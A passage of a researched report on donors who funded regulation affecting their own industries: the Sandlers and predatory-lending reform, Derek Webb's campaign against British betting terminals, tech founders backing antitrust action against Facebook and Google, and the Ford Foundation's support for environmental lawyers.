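Wachovia lost so much money in 2008 that it had to sell itself to Wells Fargo, and many people blamed the Golden West loans. A Saturday Night Live sketch captioned the Sandlers "people who should be shot", and the show's producer later apologized. Time magazine listed them among the people to blame for the crisis. Critics found it especially galling that the couple had paid for a campaign against risky lending. The Capital Research Center accused the Center for Responsible Lending of having "turned a blind eye" to its benefactors' own loans.

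The Times investigation set out the charge in the most detail. By 2006 independent brokers brought in about 60% of World Savings' loans, although Herbert Sandler called such brokers "the whores of the world". The bank tried to phone applicants to make sure they understood the terms, but it reached only about half. One broker went to prison for misleading at least 90 World Savings borrowers. In August 2008 a federal judge in South Carolina found that World Savings had broken disclosure law by telling borrowers that minimum payments *might* increase their debt, when they certainly would. Wachovia appealed the ruling.

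The Sandlers fought the coverage for months, and the Times eventually made four corrections. It removed "pariahs" from the headline, clarified the dispute over prepayment penalties, corrected the minimum payment rate from 1% to 1.5%, and explained that a former regulator had been talking about option-ARM lenders in general. The newspaper stood by the rest of the story. The CBS program 60 Minutes had relied heavily on a former World Savings salesman, who later lost his case against the company. The arbitrator found he had no proof of his accusations. CBS posted the decision online but did not correct its report.

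Columbia Journalism Review (2010) concluded that the press had "lumped the egregious with the unlucky". Its best argument is that Golden West kept its loans, so it lost money when borrowers defaulted, while many competitors sold theirs to investors. Golden West's new lending had also barely grown in the 18 months before the company was sold. But the magazine confirmed that new borrowers' credit scores had slipped and that some bad loans got through.

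### How the loans performed

Golden West lost almost nothing on its loans from 1998 to 2005, before house prices fell. By the third quarter of 2008, 6.2% of its Pick-a-Pay loans were more than 90 days late. That was somewhat better than the 8% average for option ARMs across the industry, but much worse than the 1% for Wachovia's traditional mortgages. Part of the gap with traditional mortgages probably reflects where Golden West lent, since it was concentrated in places such as inland California, where prices fell by half.

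Sudden payment increases can't explain many of these defaults. Wells Fargo expected less than a third of 1% of the loans to reach a recast before the end of 2012. Growing balances probably explain only some of them. National Mortgage News' *Deferred Interest Rises at Golden West* reports that unpaid interest doubled in the first half of 2006 to $914 million, but that was less than 1% of what borrowers owed. Golden West also usually required a down payment of at least 20%, which protects a lender from a moderate fall in home prices but not from one of 50%.

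Wachovia predicted losses of $26.1 billion on the portfolio, and Wells Fargo predicted $36 billion. Golden West's defenders estimated in 2016 that the actual losses had been $10–12 billion, and that about half came from loans Wachovia made after the purchase. The other half, $5–6 billion, would be 4% or 5% of the $122 billion in adjustable-rate loans Golden West had when it was sold. The estimate comes from an interested party, but a former Wachovia executive also told Columbia Journalism Review that half of the problem loans were made after the purchase.

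### The Center in 2025 and 2026

Marion Sandler died in 2012 and Herbert in 2019, but their foundation is still the Center's largest known funder. Grantable's *Center for Responsible Lending*, which compiles tax filings, shows $13.25 million from the foundation between 2020 and 2024, about two-thirds of all the grant money it lists. Adding the earlier $20 million brings the total to more than $33 million, not counting most of the 2010s.

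The foundation's yearly gift fell from $2.75 million in 2022 to $2 million in 2024. Over the same period the Center's income doubled to $9.7 million, so the foundation's share dropped from more than half to about a fifth. Kindora's *Sandler Foundation* lists a $2 million grant under 2026. This may be the same grant that Grantable lists under 2024, because such sites label financial years differently.

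The Center for Responsible Lending still works on mortgages and payday loans. By 2026, its *Martin Eakes* page also listed overdraft fees, debt collection, student loans and the transition to clean energy among its issues.

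## Derek Webb, a casino-games fortune against betting machines

Like the Sandlers' lending campaign, the one Derek Webb funded sought rules that would mainly affect other companies in his industry. Webb, a British professional poker player, began inventing table games for casinos in 1994. His biggest success was Three Card Poker. He sold the last of his games in 2011 and spent some of the money on the Campaign for Fairer Gambling, which campaigned to cut the maximum stake on roulette machines in British betting shops from £100 to £2. The government made that cut in April 2019.

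### How the machines worked

A fixed-odds betting terminal is an electronic machine on which betting-shop customers play roulette and other games. The British regulator held that roulette belonged only in licensed casinos. *Masked Morality, a new theory variant to explain the changes in British gambling policy* (Donoughue, 2024) describes how two men at the company Global Draw got around this in the late 1990s. They realized that a spin of roulette is a series of bets at fixed odds, and a 1963 law allowed bookmakers to take such bets by machine.

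A tax on stakes held the machines back at first. A roulette wheel has 37 numbers, and a winning bet on one of them pays 35 to 1, so the shop keeps an average of 1/37, or 2.7%, of each stake. Even a 3% tax on stakes would be more than the shop keeps. In January 2002 the government began taxing bookmakers' gross profits instead, and the terminals spread quickly.

Casinos complained about the new competition, and the regulator challenged the machines' legality. The regulator and the bookmakers avoided an expensive court case by agreeing on limits, which took effect in 2004: four terminals per shop, a maximum stake of £100 and a maximum prize of £500. The Gambling Act 2005 kept the stake and prize limits. The agreement left open whether bookmakers had introduced the terminals illegally, and Webb still maintains in *For British and American Gambling Policymakers* that they had.

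A player's average loss depends on three things:

*expected loss per hour = stake × games per hour × house edge*

The house edge is the share of each stake that the operator keeps on average. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Fixed-Odds Betting Machines* (2012) called terminal roulette a "20-second game", which works out to 180 spins an hour. Webb says casino table games involve 50 to 60 decisions an hour.

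| Game | Stake | Games per hour | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal roulette, old maximum | £100 | 180 | £486 |
| Terminal roulette | £20 | 180 | £97 |
| Terminal roulette, new maximum | £2 | 180 | £10 |
| Casino roulette | £100 | 55 | £149 |

Few people bet £100 on every spin, and results vary widely around the average. Someone who bet £100 on red 180 times in an hour would finish between about £1,800 down and £850 up roughly two-thirds of the time. The high limit was most dangerous for people who raised their bets to win back their losses.

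The campaign argued that £2 would match the limit on other gaming machines. Donoughue objects that roulette and slot machines are different products. A £1 slot bet could win £500, while £1 on a roulette number returns at most £36, so roulette needs bigger stakes to interest anyone. The formula supports part of this objection. A slot machine that keeps 8% of stakes and plays a £2 game every three seconds would take £192 an hour on average, about as much as terminal roulette at £40 a spin. At equal stakes, roulette players would therefore lose far less per hour than slot players. But a £40 limit would still have allowed much larger swings than a £2 slot machine does.

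### Webb's grievance

Webb had a personal reason to dislike the terminals. He told The Guardian that in 2007 he found one offering Three Card Poker at four or five times the speed of a casino table and with worse rules for the player. "But rather than sue I backed a campaign to make my point," he said.

In *The story of the man behind the Campaign for Fairer Gambling*, Webb estimates that players lost money on this version nearly ten times as fast. That would fit a game played five times as fast with about twice the house edge. He also says he could have asked the machines' suppliers for a fee, but he didn't want income from a game he considered unfair. A fee of 5p a day on each of 20,000 machines would have brought in £1,000 a day.

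### From research to the £2 limit

Webb and his partner, Hannah O'Donnell, founded and funded the campaign Stop the FOBTs, named after the terminals' initials. They launched it at the House of Commons in February 2013. David Lammy, a Labour member of Parliament, hosted the meeting, according to a University of Birmingham account.

Webb hired people who knew the betting industry and Parliament. Adrian Parkinson had managed machines for a betting company and became a whistle-blower on the BBC program *Panorama*. Matt Zarb-Cousin had worked for two Labour members of Parliament and later joined the Labour leader's staff, according to PoliticsHome's *Anti-FOBT campaigner joins Labour leader's office*.

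Some of the research came from Bacta, the trade body for amusement arcades, which compete with betting shops. Bacta had commissioned a study of the terminals' economics from the consultants NERA, but decided not to publish it and gave it to Webb. Webb (2026), in *I'm not a dodgy donor*, says that the study informed research in Parliament. He also says that he never accepted funding from others, but the free study was itself a contribution.

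Webb also supported an all-party parliamentary group on the terminals, and Donoughue describes him as its funder. Such groups have no formal powers, but they bring together politicians from different parties and publish reports. Donoughue also says that other parts of the gambling industry sometimes sided with the campaigners.

The government department responsible for gambling resisted for several years. Donoughue says it wanted better evidence that the terminals caused gambling problems. The department opened a review in 2016, consulted on limits between £2 and £50, and chose £2 in May 2018. Tracey Crouch, the Conservative minister who had backed the cut, resigned that November when the government planned to delay it until October 2019. The government then brought the date forward to April 2019.

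The campaign got exactly the limit it had asked for, which Zarb-Cousin called unusual in *A new context means a new approach to advance the debate*. Labour politicians had been complaining about clusters of betting shops in poorer areas before the campaign began. Donoughue also attributes much of the result to Crouch, and thinks the bookmakers' complacency mattered too.

Webb wrote during the campaign's early years that it had cost him and O'Donnell nearly £500,000, plus time they valued at about the same amount. The £500,000 was about 3% of what they had sold their games for in 2011. The final cost was higher because the campaign continued for years, and Webb also paid for legal support for whistle-blowers who had worked for the bookmaker Ladbrokes.

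### Betting shops after April 2019

Britain's betting shops had 32,652 of the terminals just before the new limit and 84 in 2020–21, according to Donoughue. Webb had put the terminals' revenue at more than £1.5 billion a year, or about £170,000 for each of roughly 8,800 shops. Bookmakers kept some of that revenue because customers could still play £2 slot games in the same shops.

The campaign often cited a much larger number, the £40 billion that customers staked on the terminals in the year to March 2012. Most of that was money people had just won and bet again. At roulette's house edge of 2.7%, customers staking £40 billion would lose about £1.1 billion. The terminals also offered games with a higher edge.

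The number of betting shops fell from 8,320 to 7,681 in the year to March 2020, according to a post on LabourList (2020) that the campaign sponsored. That is a fall of nearly 8%, not the 6% given in the post. Britain lost 639 shops that year, after a net loss of fewer than 500 over the previous 11 years. The post nevertheless describes the closures as "in line with the trend" and attributes them to bookmakers moving customers online, where their taxes and staff costs were lower. The bookmaker William Hill said in July 2019 that it would close about 700 shops because of the new limit. The limit probably caused a good part of the fall, although the fall was far smaller than bookmakers had warned.

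Donoughue points out that nobody did follow-up research on whether the cut reduced problem gambling. The campaign's own explanation for the closures implies that some customers went online, where slots then had no legal stake limit.

### The charge that Webb was helping casinos and arcades

The bookmakers' trade association accused Webb early on of having an "assumed commercial motive", according to PoliticsHome's *Is the FOBT issue about to become an FOBT scandal*. Donoughue, who has consulted for gambling companies for 30 years, calls the campaign "a well-funded effort by an industry competitor". Casinos and arcades did compete with betting shops, and the arcades' trade body gave the campaign real help.

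Webb answers that he had sold his games and had never earned anything from gambling machines. He also cites an American antitrust case he won against a rival game supplier, in which the jury decided that his games competed with other companies' table games but not with slot machines. Webb argues that if his games did not compete with slot machines inside casinos, they could hardly compete with terminals in betting shops.

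The verdict is weak evidence on this point because it concerned the products casinos chose between when they licensed a game, while the bookmakers' complaint was about where gamblers spent their money. A casino that gained customers from betting shops might well license more tables. Whether raising rivals' costs could have been Webb's motive depends on how much of the casinos' gain would have reached him.

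### What Webb still owned

Webb's money was still tied to casino games for most of the campaign. The buyer in 2011 was Galaxy Gaming, a small Las Vegas company that licenses table games to casinos. It agreed to pay $23 million but had little cash, so it paid $800,000 in shares, split equally between Webb and O'Donnell, and promised the rest in monthly installments with interest. Galaxy Gaming's *Form 8-K* (2011) shows that the games secured the debt.

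Webb wrote that the installments were fixed and did "not vary with game performance", but Galaxy could make smaller payments, at a higher interest rate, if the games earned too little. Poor sales could delay Webb's payments without reducing the amount owed, unless Galaxy went bankrupt.

Galaxy Gaming (2015) reported repaying about $6.2 million of this debt in 2014 and 2015, while Stop the FOBTs was running. It replaced the debt with a loan from another lender in August 2016 (Galaxy Gaming, 2016). Webb's statement in *Gambling Behaviour Part Three* that he had "no commercial interest in the games" is therefore hard to accept for any date before then.

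Webb also kept shares in Galaxy Gaming. In June 2019, two months after the stake limit took effect, Webb (2019) told the US financial regulator in *Schedule 13D* that he owned 1,714,286 shares. His stake had just risen from about 4% of the company to 9.9% because Galaxy had forced out its majority owner. Galaxy valued that owner's shares at $39.1 million. At the same price per share, Webb's would be worth about $2.9 million.

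These interests were real but too small to explain the campaign. In 2015 Galaxy earned about $2,200 a year from each table using its products. If the £2 limit had led British casinos to add 100 such tables, Galaxy would have taken in another $220,000 a year. Webb's share, even at 9.9% and before any costs, would have been about $22,000. He and O'Donnell had spent more than 20 times that within the campaign's first few years. Webb had also disclosed, without naming the company, that he and O'Donnell each held less than 5% of it.

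Profit is a poor explanation for Webb's spending. Anger at what bookmakers had done to his game and a belief that the terminals hurt people explain it better. But the campaign put almost none of his wealth at risk, because he owned no betting shops and the rule was more likely to help Galaxy slightly than to hurt it. He counts as a donor who funded regulation of his own industry only if that industry is defined as gambling as a whole.

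### Online games, taxes and politics

Webb later proposed restrictions on products closer to the casino games that made his fortune. The parliamentary group on the terminals changed its name in January 2019 and turned to online gambling. That September, in *Written evidence (GAM0027)*, Webb asked a House of Lords committee to support stake limits for online slots and an end to misleading bonus offers. He also wanted to slow online casino table games to one decision a minute, about the speed of a live table.

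That last rule could have cost him money. Galaxy licensed games to gambling websites, and it owned 21+3, a blackjack side bet Webb invented. If the rule had cut Galaxy's value by 10%, a $2.9 million stake would have lost $290,000. The true effect was probably much smaller, since Galaxy sold mainly to physical casinos in many countries. Some of those casinos might have gained customers from slower websites.

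Webb has been much gentler with live casino games. He told the Lords that these games should be legal, and he has written without disapproval of London gamblers betting £1,000 at a time on 21+3. He argues that casino customers can usually afford their losses and play slowly in company, while terminal players were poorer and played fast and alone. The distinction is reasonable, but it also spares the business that made him rich.

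In 2025, Britain limited stakes on online slots to £5 a spin, or £2 for players under 25. By then Webb had moved on to taxes. *Turning the tables* (Davies, 2024) describes him backing a push to raise up to £3 billion a year more from gambling companies. The November 2025 budget partly met that demand by raising the duty on online casino games from 21% to 40% from April 2026. The duty covers online table games as well as slots, so it applies to the kind of product Webb used to sell. Many other people had also asked for the increase.

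He has also taken the campaign to the United States, where he lives. GGB News' *Derek Webb, table game inventor, founder, the Campaign for Fairer Gambling* reports that he is now targeting illegal and legal gambling websites. Physical casinos compete with many of these sites, though some casino companies run their own.

Webb has given to different political parties in pursuit of gambling reform. He funded the Liberal Democrats while they were in government with the Conservatives. Before 2019 he paid for an analyst to work on gambling policy for Tom Watson, then Labour's deputy leader. In 2024 he gave to both Labour and the Liberal Democrats because he was unhappy with the Conservatives' slow progress. By August 2026 he had given Labour nothing more and had called its gambling minister "useless".

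The arcades have turned against him. In 2026 Coinslot, a trade publication close to Bacta, accused him of a "scattergun attack on industry" after he urged the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to tighten gambling rules. Citing a NERA study that he commissioned, Webb now argues that slot machines, as well as online gambling, create few jobs and do little for the wider economy. If he had been working for the arcades, he would be unlikely to attack their main product. He replied to Coinslot that he had "no commercial interest whatsoever", which would mean that he had sold his Galaxy shares by then.

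## Technology founders and investors who fund action against large technology companies

Like Derek Webb, the best-known technology donors who have turned against Facebook and Google had little to lose from the rules they sought. Chris Hughes co-founded Facebook but sold his shares seven years before he called for its breakup. Pierre Omidyar founded eBay, which was not the target of the cases he supported. Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor, still owned shares while he criticized the company, but he is known for a book and his own lobbying rather than for donations.

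### What antitrust law can order

A company breaks US antitrust law if it gains or keeps a monopoly by unfairly shutting out competitors, for instance by buying them before they grow. Having a monopoly is not itself illegal. Government lawyers must first prove that the company dominates a market and then that it used unlawful methods. If they succeed, a judge can order the company to stop a practice, share data with rivals or sell part of its business. The order binds only the company that lost the case.

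A breakup may cost shareholders less than one might expect. The apicciano blog at the City University of New York quotes Hughes's explanation that Facebook's shareholders would at first own stock in each of the new companies. Someone with 1% of Facebook would then have 1% each of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. They would lose money only if the three were worth less in total as separate companies, perhaps because they had to compete for the same advertisers. John D. Rockefeller grew richer after the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil because shares in the successor companies rose.

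Google's shareholders seem to have feared a harsh ruling. In September 2025, shares in its parent company, Alphabet, rose about 9% the day after a judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Someone with $10 million of the stock gained about $900,000. The same ruling spared Google other penalties, so the Chrome decision accounts for only part of that gain.

### Chris Hughes and the Anti-Monopoly Fund

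Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, was Mark Zuckerberg's roommate at Harvard. He left the company in 2007 and eventually sold nearly $500 million of its stock, according to *Inside Chris Hughes's campaign to break up Facebook*, an article reposted by the Open Markets Institute. WHYY's *Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes* dates the sale to 2012 and adds that he did not invest in any social media company. He therefore had no stake in Facebook or any other social media company in May 2019, when The New York Times published his essay *It's Time to Break Up Facebook* (Hughes, 2019). In it, he called for the government to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Facebook, ban Facebook from buying other companies for several years, and create a new federal agency to protect privacy.

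That summer Hughes visited a dozen lawmakers and regulators, including officials at the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law. At some meetings he and his collaborators presented a 39-page slide deck. Two antitrust scholars had developed its argument that Facebook had become a monopoly and suppressed competition by buying its rivals.

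In October 2019 Hughes and the Economic Security Project, a non-profit he co-chaired, started a $10 million Anti-Monopoly Fund. The money came from foundations and individual donors, according to the project's announcement, *Anti-Monopoly Fund to take on corporate influence and rebuild civic power* (2019). Early partners included the Ford Foundation and George Soros's Open Society Foundations. The announcement does not specify how much of the $10 million came from Hughes.

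Only some of the Anti-Monopoly Fund's money was for action against technology companies. The Washington Post's *Facebook co-founder and critic Chris Hughes spearheads a $10 million ‘anti-monopoly’ fund* (2019) describes plans to also support groups working on farming and medicine. The first grants, worth about $3 million, went to organizations including Freedom from Facebook, the Open Markets Institute and the Museum of Capitalism, according to the Economic Security Project's *Anti-Monopoly Fund announces first round of investments* (2019). BloombergQuint's *Anti-Monopoly Fund Funnels $1 Million into Antitrust Efforts* reports that the fund gave another $1,625,000 to 14 groups in 2020.

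By 2022 the fund had put more than $11 million into the field. Economic Security Project's *From Moment to Movement* (2022) names its two key fights as the regulation of large technology companies and unequal access to vaccines during the pandemic.

### Pierre Omidyar and the case against Facebook

Omidyar still had a large stake in the technology industry when he began funding this work. Inside Philanthropy's *Anti-Monopoly Money* (2019) reports that he sat on eBay's board and was among its top shareholders. His philanthropic organization, Omidyar Network, gave $1 million to the fund Hughes had started.

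In 2020 Omidyar Network went further and published outlines of possible antitrust cases. It introduced the first paper, about Google, in May with *Antitrust Experts Raise New Concerns about Google’s Digital Advertising Dominance* (2020), and the second, about Facebook, in June with *Roadmap for an antitrust case against Facebook* (2020). Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist, wrote both papers with David Dinielli, an adviser to Omidyar Network. Scott Morton and Dinielli had both worked in the Justice Department's antitrust division. Public Knowledge, a Washington think tank that also received money from the Anti-Monopoly Fund, collaborated on the Facebook paper, according to Deb and Rossi of Omidyar Network.

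The Facebook paper used public information that Britain's competition regulator had gathered, and argued that Facebook had bought Instagram, WhatsApp and other young companies to prevent them from becoming rivals. Facebook had paid far more for them than they seemed to be worth, and according to the paper, the purchases made little sense as a way to make its business more efficient.

An antitrust case against Facebook could not rest on higher prices for users, because the service is free. Omidyar Network argued that Facebook harmed users in other ways, through weaker innovation, less choice and misleading practices that got them to hand over personal data.

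On December 9, 2020, the FTC and more than 40 state attorneys general sued Facebook (now Meta), arguing that it had protected a monopoly by buying rivals. Omidyar Network pointed out in a statement that day, *FTC v Facebook* (2020), that the suits followed its own paper and made a similar argument.

The timing does not show that regulators used the paper. Facebook had disclosed the FTC's investigation in July 2019, almost a year before the paper appeared, and Hughes was already presenting the same argument to officials. The FTC could also demand internal emails and documents from Facebook, so it had much better evidence than a paper based on public sources. The paper may have done more to help journalists and legislators understand the case.

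Critics thought the case was weak from the start. *An Analysis of the “Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook”* argued that the Roadmap's evidence of monopoly was equally consistent with a competitive, fast-changing market. It concluded that a suit under US law was neither justified nor likely to succeed. The trial judge eventually ruled for Meta, but by then TikTok had grown into a major competitor, so the market was different from the one a judge would have seen in 2020.

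Omidyar Network also supported groups that campaign for tougher enforcement. It gave the American Economic Liberties Project $845,500 between 2021 and 2024, about 9% of the grants listed in Grantable's *American Economic Liberties Project*. The Sandlers' foundation, whose money came from mortgages, gave $2.75 million, and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, whose money came from oil, gave $400,000. Together they gave almost four times as much as Omidyar Network.

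### The support for Frances Haugen

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents and accused the company of putting profits before users' safety. RealClearPolicy's *The Tech Billionaire Aiding the Facebook Whistleblower* (2021) reprints the opening of a Politico story that revealed eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's financial support for her effort. The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower* reports that his organizations had given $150,000 to Whistleblower Aid, the non-profit that represented Haugen, and that his group Luminate handled her press work in Europe.

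The European work was well timed because legislators there were already considering new rules for online platforms. The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022, and Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023. Both require large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks to users. The maximum fines are 6% of worldwide revenue under the EU law and 10% under the British one.

These laws bind Meta, and they have lasted. Haugen's testimony gave supporters vivid evidence, but both laws had been proposed before she came forward. Omidyar's contribution is even harder to isolate, because newspapers would have covered her disclosures without a publicist.

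eBay had little to fear from most of this activity. As an online marketplace, it does have to follow parts of the EU law, though not the extra duties for the largest platforms. It also competes with Amazon and Facebook Marketplace, so rules that weakened those companies might have helped it. For every $1 billion of eBay stock Omidyar owned, a rise of just 0.1% would have covered his $1 million gift to the Anti-Monopoly Fund. But raising rivals' costs is an unconvincing motive for the Facebook campaign. Selling Instagram and WhatsApp would have left Facebook Marketplace running as before.

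### Roger McNamee kept his shares

McNamee advised Zuckerberg in Facebook's early years. In February 2019, he published *Zucked*, a book attacking the company. Abril (2019) reported that he had left investing but still owned Facebook shares.

He deliberately kept his shares because he did not want people to accuse him of criticizing a company "whose stock I had just sold", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. In an extract quoted by Entrepreneur, he called his criticism "a matter of principle" and pointed to his shares as evidence. The Rockefeller charities took the opposite view and sold their oil holdings.

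McNamee's sincerity is easier to believe because he kept his shares, though how much easier depends on the size of his holding. He may also have expected reform to protect the company from a worse scandal later.

McNamee told his Stanford audience that he was lobbying the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission about privacy. He did not specify the rules he wanted or name the people he was working with. He also spoke favorably of Senator Elizabeth Warren's plan to break up the largest technology companies. He clearly had exposure to the industry and wanted government action, but he does not meet the definition of an own-industry donor because he has made no known gift.

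### How the Meta and Google cases stand

By September 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department had lost all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

| Federal case | Did the judge find an illegal monopoly? | Did the judge order a sale? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, social networking | No, in 2025 | No | FTC appeal pending |
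| Google, search | Yes, in 2024 | No, in 2025 | Both sides have appealed |
| Google, advertising technology | Yes, in 2025 | No, in 2026 | Google has appealed |

The FTC's case against Meta came closest to what Hughes had wanted. A loss could have forced the company to spin off Instagram and WhatsApp (Associated Press, 2026). But on November 18, 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta did not hold a monopoly in social networking. The FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopoly at the time of the trial, and Boasberg found that Meta faced strong competition from TikTok and YouTube. He had dismissed the states' separate suit in 2021 because they had waited too long to sue after Meta bought the two apps.

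The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026 and maintained that Meta had bought Instagram and WhatsApp because they were competitive threats. In October, it was still urging the appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

The government did better in the Google cases until the judges chose the remedies. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta let Google keep Chrome and continue sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Government lawyers want the appeals court to reverse the revenue-sharing decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9.

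The advertising case concerned the business that Omidyar Network's first paper had examined. Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered changes to Google's advertising technology on September 2, 2026, but refused to make the company sell any of it. She wrote that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Google has appealed, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

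Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 45% in the year after the search ruling, adding $1.3 trillion to its value, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Enthusiasm for AI explains much of that rise. The orders may still help Google's competitors, but investors who held their Alphabet shares throughout have sacrificed little.

### The bills that failed in Congress

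Lawsuits depend on old laws and can take many years, so Omidyar Network also asked Congress for new laws. The most important bill was the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have stopped the largest platforms from unfairly favoring their own products. The Open App Markets Act would have loosened Apple's and Google's control over phone apps. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved both bills by wide margins in early 2022, but neither reached a vote of the full Senate before that Congress ended.

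The first bill would not have applied to eBay. It covered platforms whose owners had a market value or yearly US sales above $550 billion, and eBay was worth less than a tenth of that. Omidyar could have supported it without risk to his main holding.

Congress did pass two smaller antitrust measures in December 2022. One raised the fees companies pay for government review of very large mergers, which helps fund enforcement. The other made it easier for states to keep antitrust suits in the courts where they filed them.

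Haugen's disclosures also increased support for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to protect minors from certain harms. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended.

### How few of Facebook's millionaires took part

Press reports before Facebook's 2012 public offering predicted that it would create about 1,000 millionaires. If that is roughly right, Hughes is 0.1% of them. This is only a rough indication of how rare such donors are, because others may have given privately and more people have made fortunes from Facebook since 2012. Their apparent rarity fits surveys in which technology entrepreneurs mostly opposed business regulation.

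Technology founders and investors more often criticized large technology companies in public than funded efforts to regulate them. Facebook's first president, Sean Parker, and its former executive Chamath Palihapitiya both said that social media was doing harm. Brian Acton, who became a billionaire when Facebook bought WhatsApp, told people to delete Facebook. He also put $50 million into Signal, a private messaging service, which gave users an alternative without regulating Facebook. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, has funded work on AI policy.

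Selling Facebook shares did not make people support regulation either. The investor Peter Thiel had 63,550 shares left in August 2019, about 0.1% of what he held in 2012 (Morris, 2019, *Peter Thiel Has Largely Sold All of His Facebook Stock*). He had almost as little financial exposure to Facebook as Hughes but stayed on its board until 2022.

The opposition had much more money, and most of it came from companies. Facebook spent about $20 million on federal lobbying in 2021, nearly twice what the Anti-Monopoly Fund gave out in its first three years. Facebook also funded the American Edge Project, a group that campaigned against new antitrust laws. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has backed Meta in the current appeal, according to MediaPost's *Chamber Of Commerce Backs Meta In Monopoly Battle* (2026).

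When a company pays for its own defense, its founders bear only part of the expense, in proportion to their shares. Zuckerberg controlled about 60% of Facebook's votes but owned only about 13% of its shares, so he bore about $2.6 million of the $20 million it spent on lobbying.

Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Alphabet, was one of the rich people on the other side. He and Google had both given money to New America, the think tank where Barry Lynn ran the Open Markets program. In 2017 Lynn praised a $2.7 billion European fine against Google. Lynn says that Schmidt complained to New America's head, who then forced Lynn and his team out. She denies that the praise was the reason and says Lynn had been a difficult colleague.

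### Friendships, access and the missing financial cost

The best evidence would come from a donor who had a stake in a company while funding action against it, but none of these three is known to have done both. Hughes and Omidyar funded action against Facebook but had no known shares in it, while McNamee had shares but made no known gift. Marc Benioff, by contrast, still ran Salesforce when he funded a campaign to tax it.

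Defenders of these donors can reply that a person can lose more than money. Hughes called Zuckerberg a friend and acknowledged that the friendship might end, according to Slashdot. But he wrote that they had last met in the summer of 2017, almost two years before the article, so they may have been less close by then. McNamee risked his access to company founders, which is valuable to a technology investor, but he had already retired from investing.

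Social pressure can influence people who still have ties to the industry. Palihapitiya said he felt "tremendous guilt" about his time at Facebook, then softened his criticism after an angry call from Sheryl Sandberg, the company's second-in-command, according to The Verge (2019). People with such ties often still own shares, so they face social pressure and also stand to lose money. Those who have sold their shares and no longer have ties to the industry largely avoid both problems.

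Hughes hoped to make it easier for others to speak, and said his criticism might provide "cover to a lot of other folks", including people who still worked at Facebook. Former insiders can also give a campaign credibility that an outside foundation's money cannot. Anamitra Deb of Omidyar Network made this point about the Anti-Monopoly Fund's backers, whose involvement suggested that even people who knew the industry thought it had gone too far. A former insider's public support may therefore help a campaign more than their money does.

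## Foundations after their founders

Hughes and Omidyar chose what to fund themselves. When a founder leaves money to a foundation, trustees and staff eventually make that choice, and many of them have never worked in the founder's industry. They can fund efforts to regulate it without losing money themselves. The Rockefeller charities are a partial example, since family members still lead their boards. The Ford Foundation became much more independent of its founding family, and the Pew Charitable Trusts, which conservative donors built on oil money, became a large funder of environmental campaigns. The big foundations with tobacco money, however, have funded almost no work on cigarette laws.

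### How the Fords gave up control

Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, created the Ford Foundation in 1936 with a gift of $25,000. The foundation says its original aim was to serve "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947. Their bequests made the foundation the largest in the world, according to *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended...* (2024), by Walker, then the foundation's president, and Ford, a grandson of Edsel.

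The family had a tax reason for being so generous. It left nonvoting shares to the foundation and kept the voting shares, so it avoided a huge inheritance tax bill and kept control of Ford Motor. This tax motive may help explain why nobody wrote down a more specific purpose for the foundation.

Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, then gave up control of the foundation. Capital Research Center's *Joel Fleishman Muddies the Waters of Philanthropic History* (2018) dates this to a document he signed in 1948, which left him and his brother Benson with two votes on a board of 16. Henry told a congressional committee in 1952 that with so much money involved it would "hardly be right for one family" to decide how to spend it.

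The Ford Foundation's main asset was 3,089,908 non-voting shares of Ford Motor, according to Time's *Ford Stock for Sale*. To prepare for a public sale, the company exchanged each share for 15 new ones, giving the foundation about 46.3 million. Time's *The Ford Family Sells* explains that these shares would gain votes once the public owned them, and that the family would keep 40% of the votes. The foundation planned to sell about 7 million shares at first, but in January 1956 it sold 10.2 million at $64.50 each, for about $658 million. It kept selling until 1974 to diversify its investments, according to *Ford Foundation* on Kris Yotam's wiki. It therefore still owned some Ford Motor stock when it began paying environmental lawyers.

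### The lawyers Ford paid for

Public-interest lawyers represent people and causes that can't pay normal legal fees, such as residents who breathe polluted air. Charles Halpern helped start one of the first public-interest law firms, the Center for Law and Social Policy. His *Public Interest Law* (Halpern, 1976) names seven groups that relied heavily on the Ford Foundation and a few other foundations. They include the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Environmental Defense Fund, which are now among the largest environmental groups in the United States. *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (Sabin, 2015) describes the leading environmental law groups of the time as "predominantly funded by the Ford Foundation".

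The Ford Foundation's grants were large for such a new field. It gave $100,000 for lawsuits against the pesticide DDT and $410,000 to launch the Natural Resources Defense Council, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of mostly conservative donors. The Roundtable's *Ford Invents Advocacy Philanthropy* cites a 1975 survey of 86 public-interest law groups, which had received $61 million from donors in five years, more than half of it from Ford.

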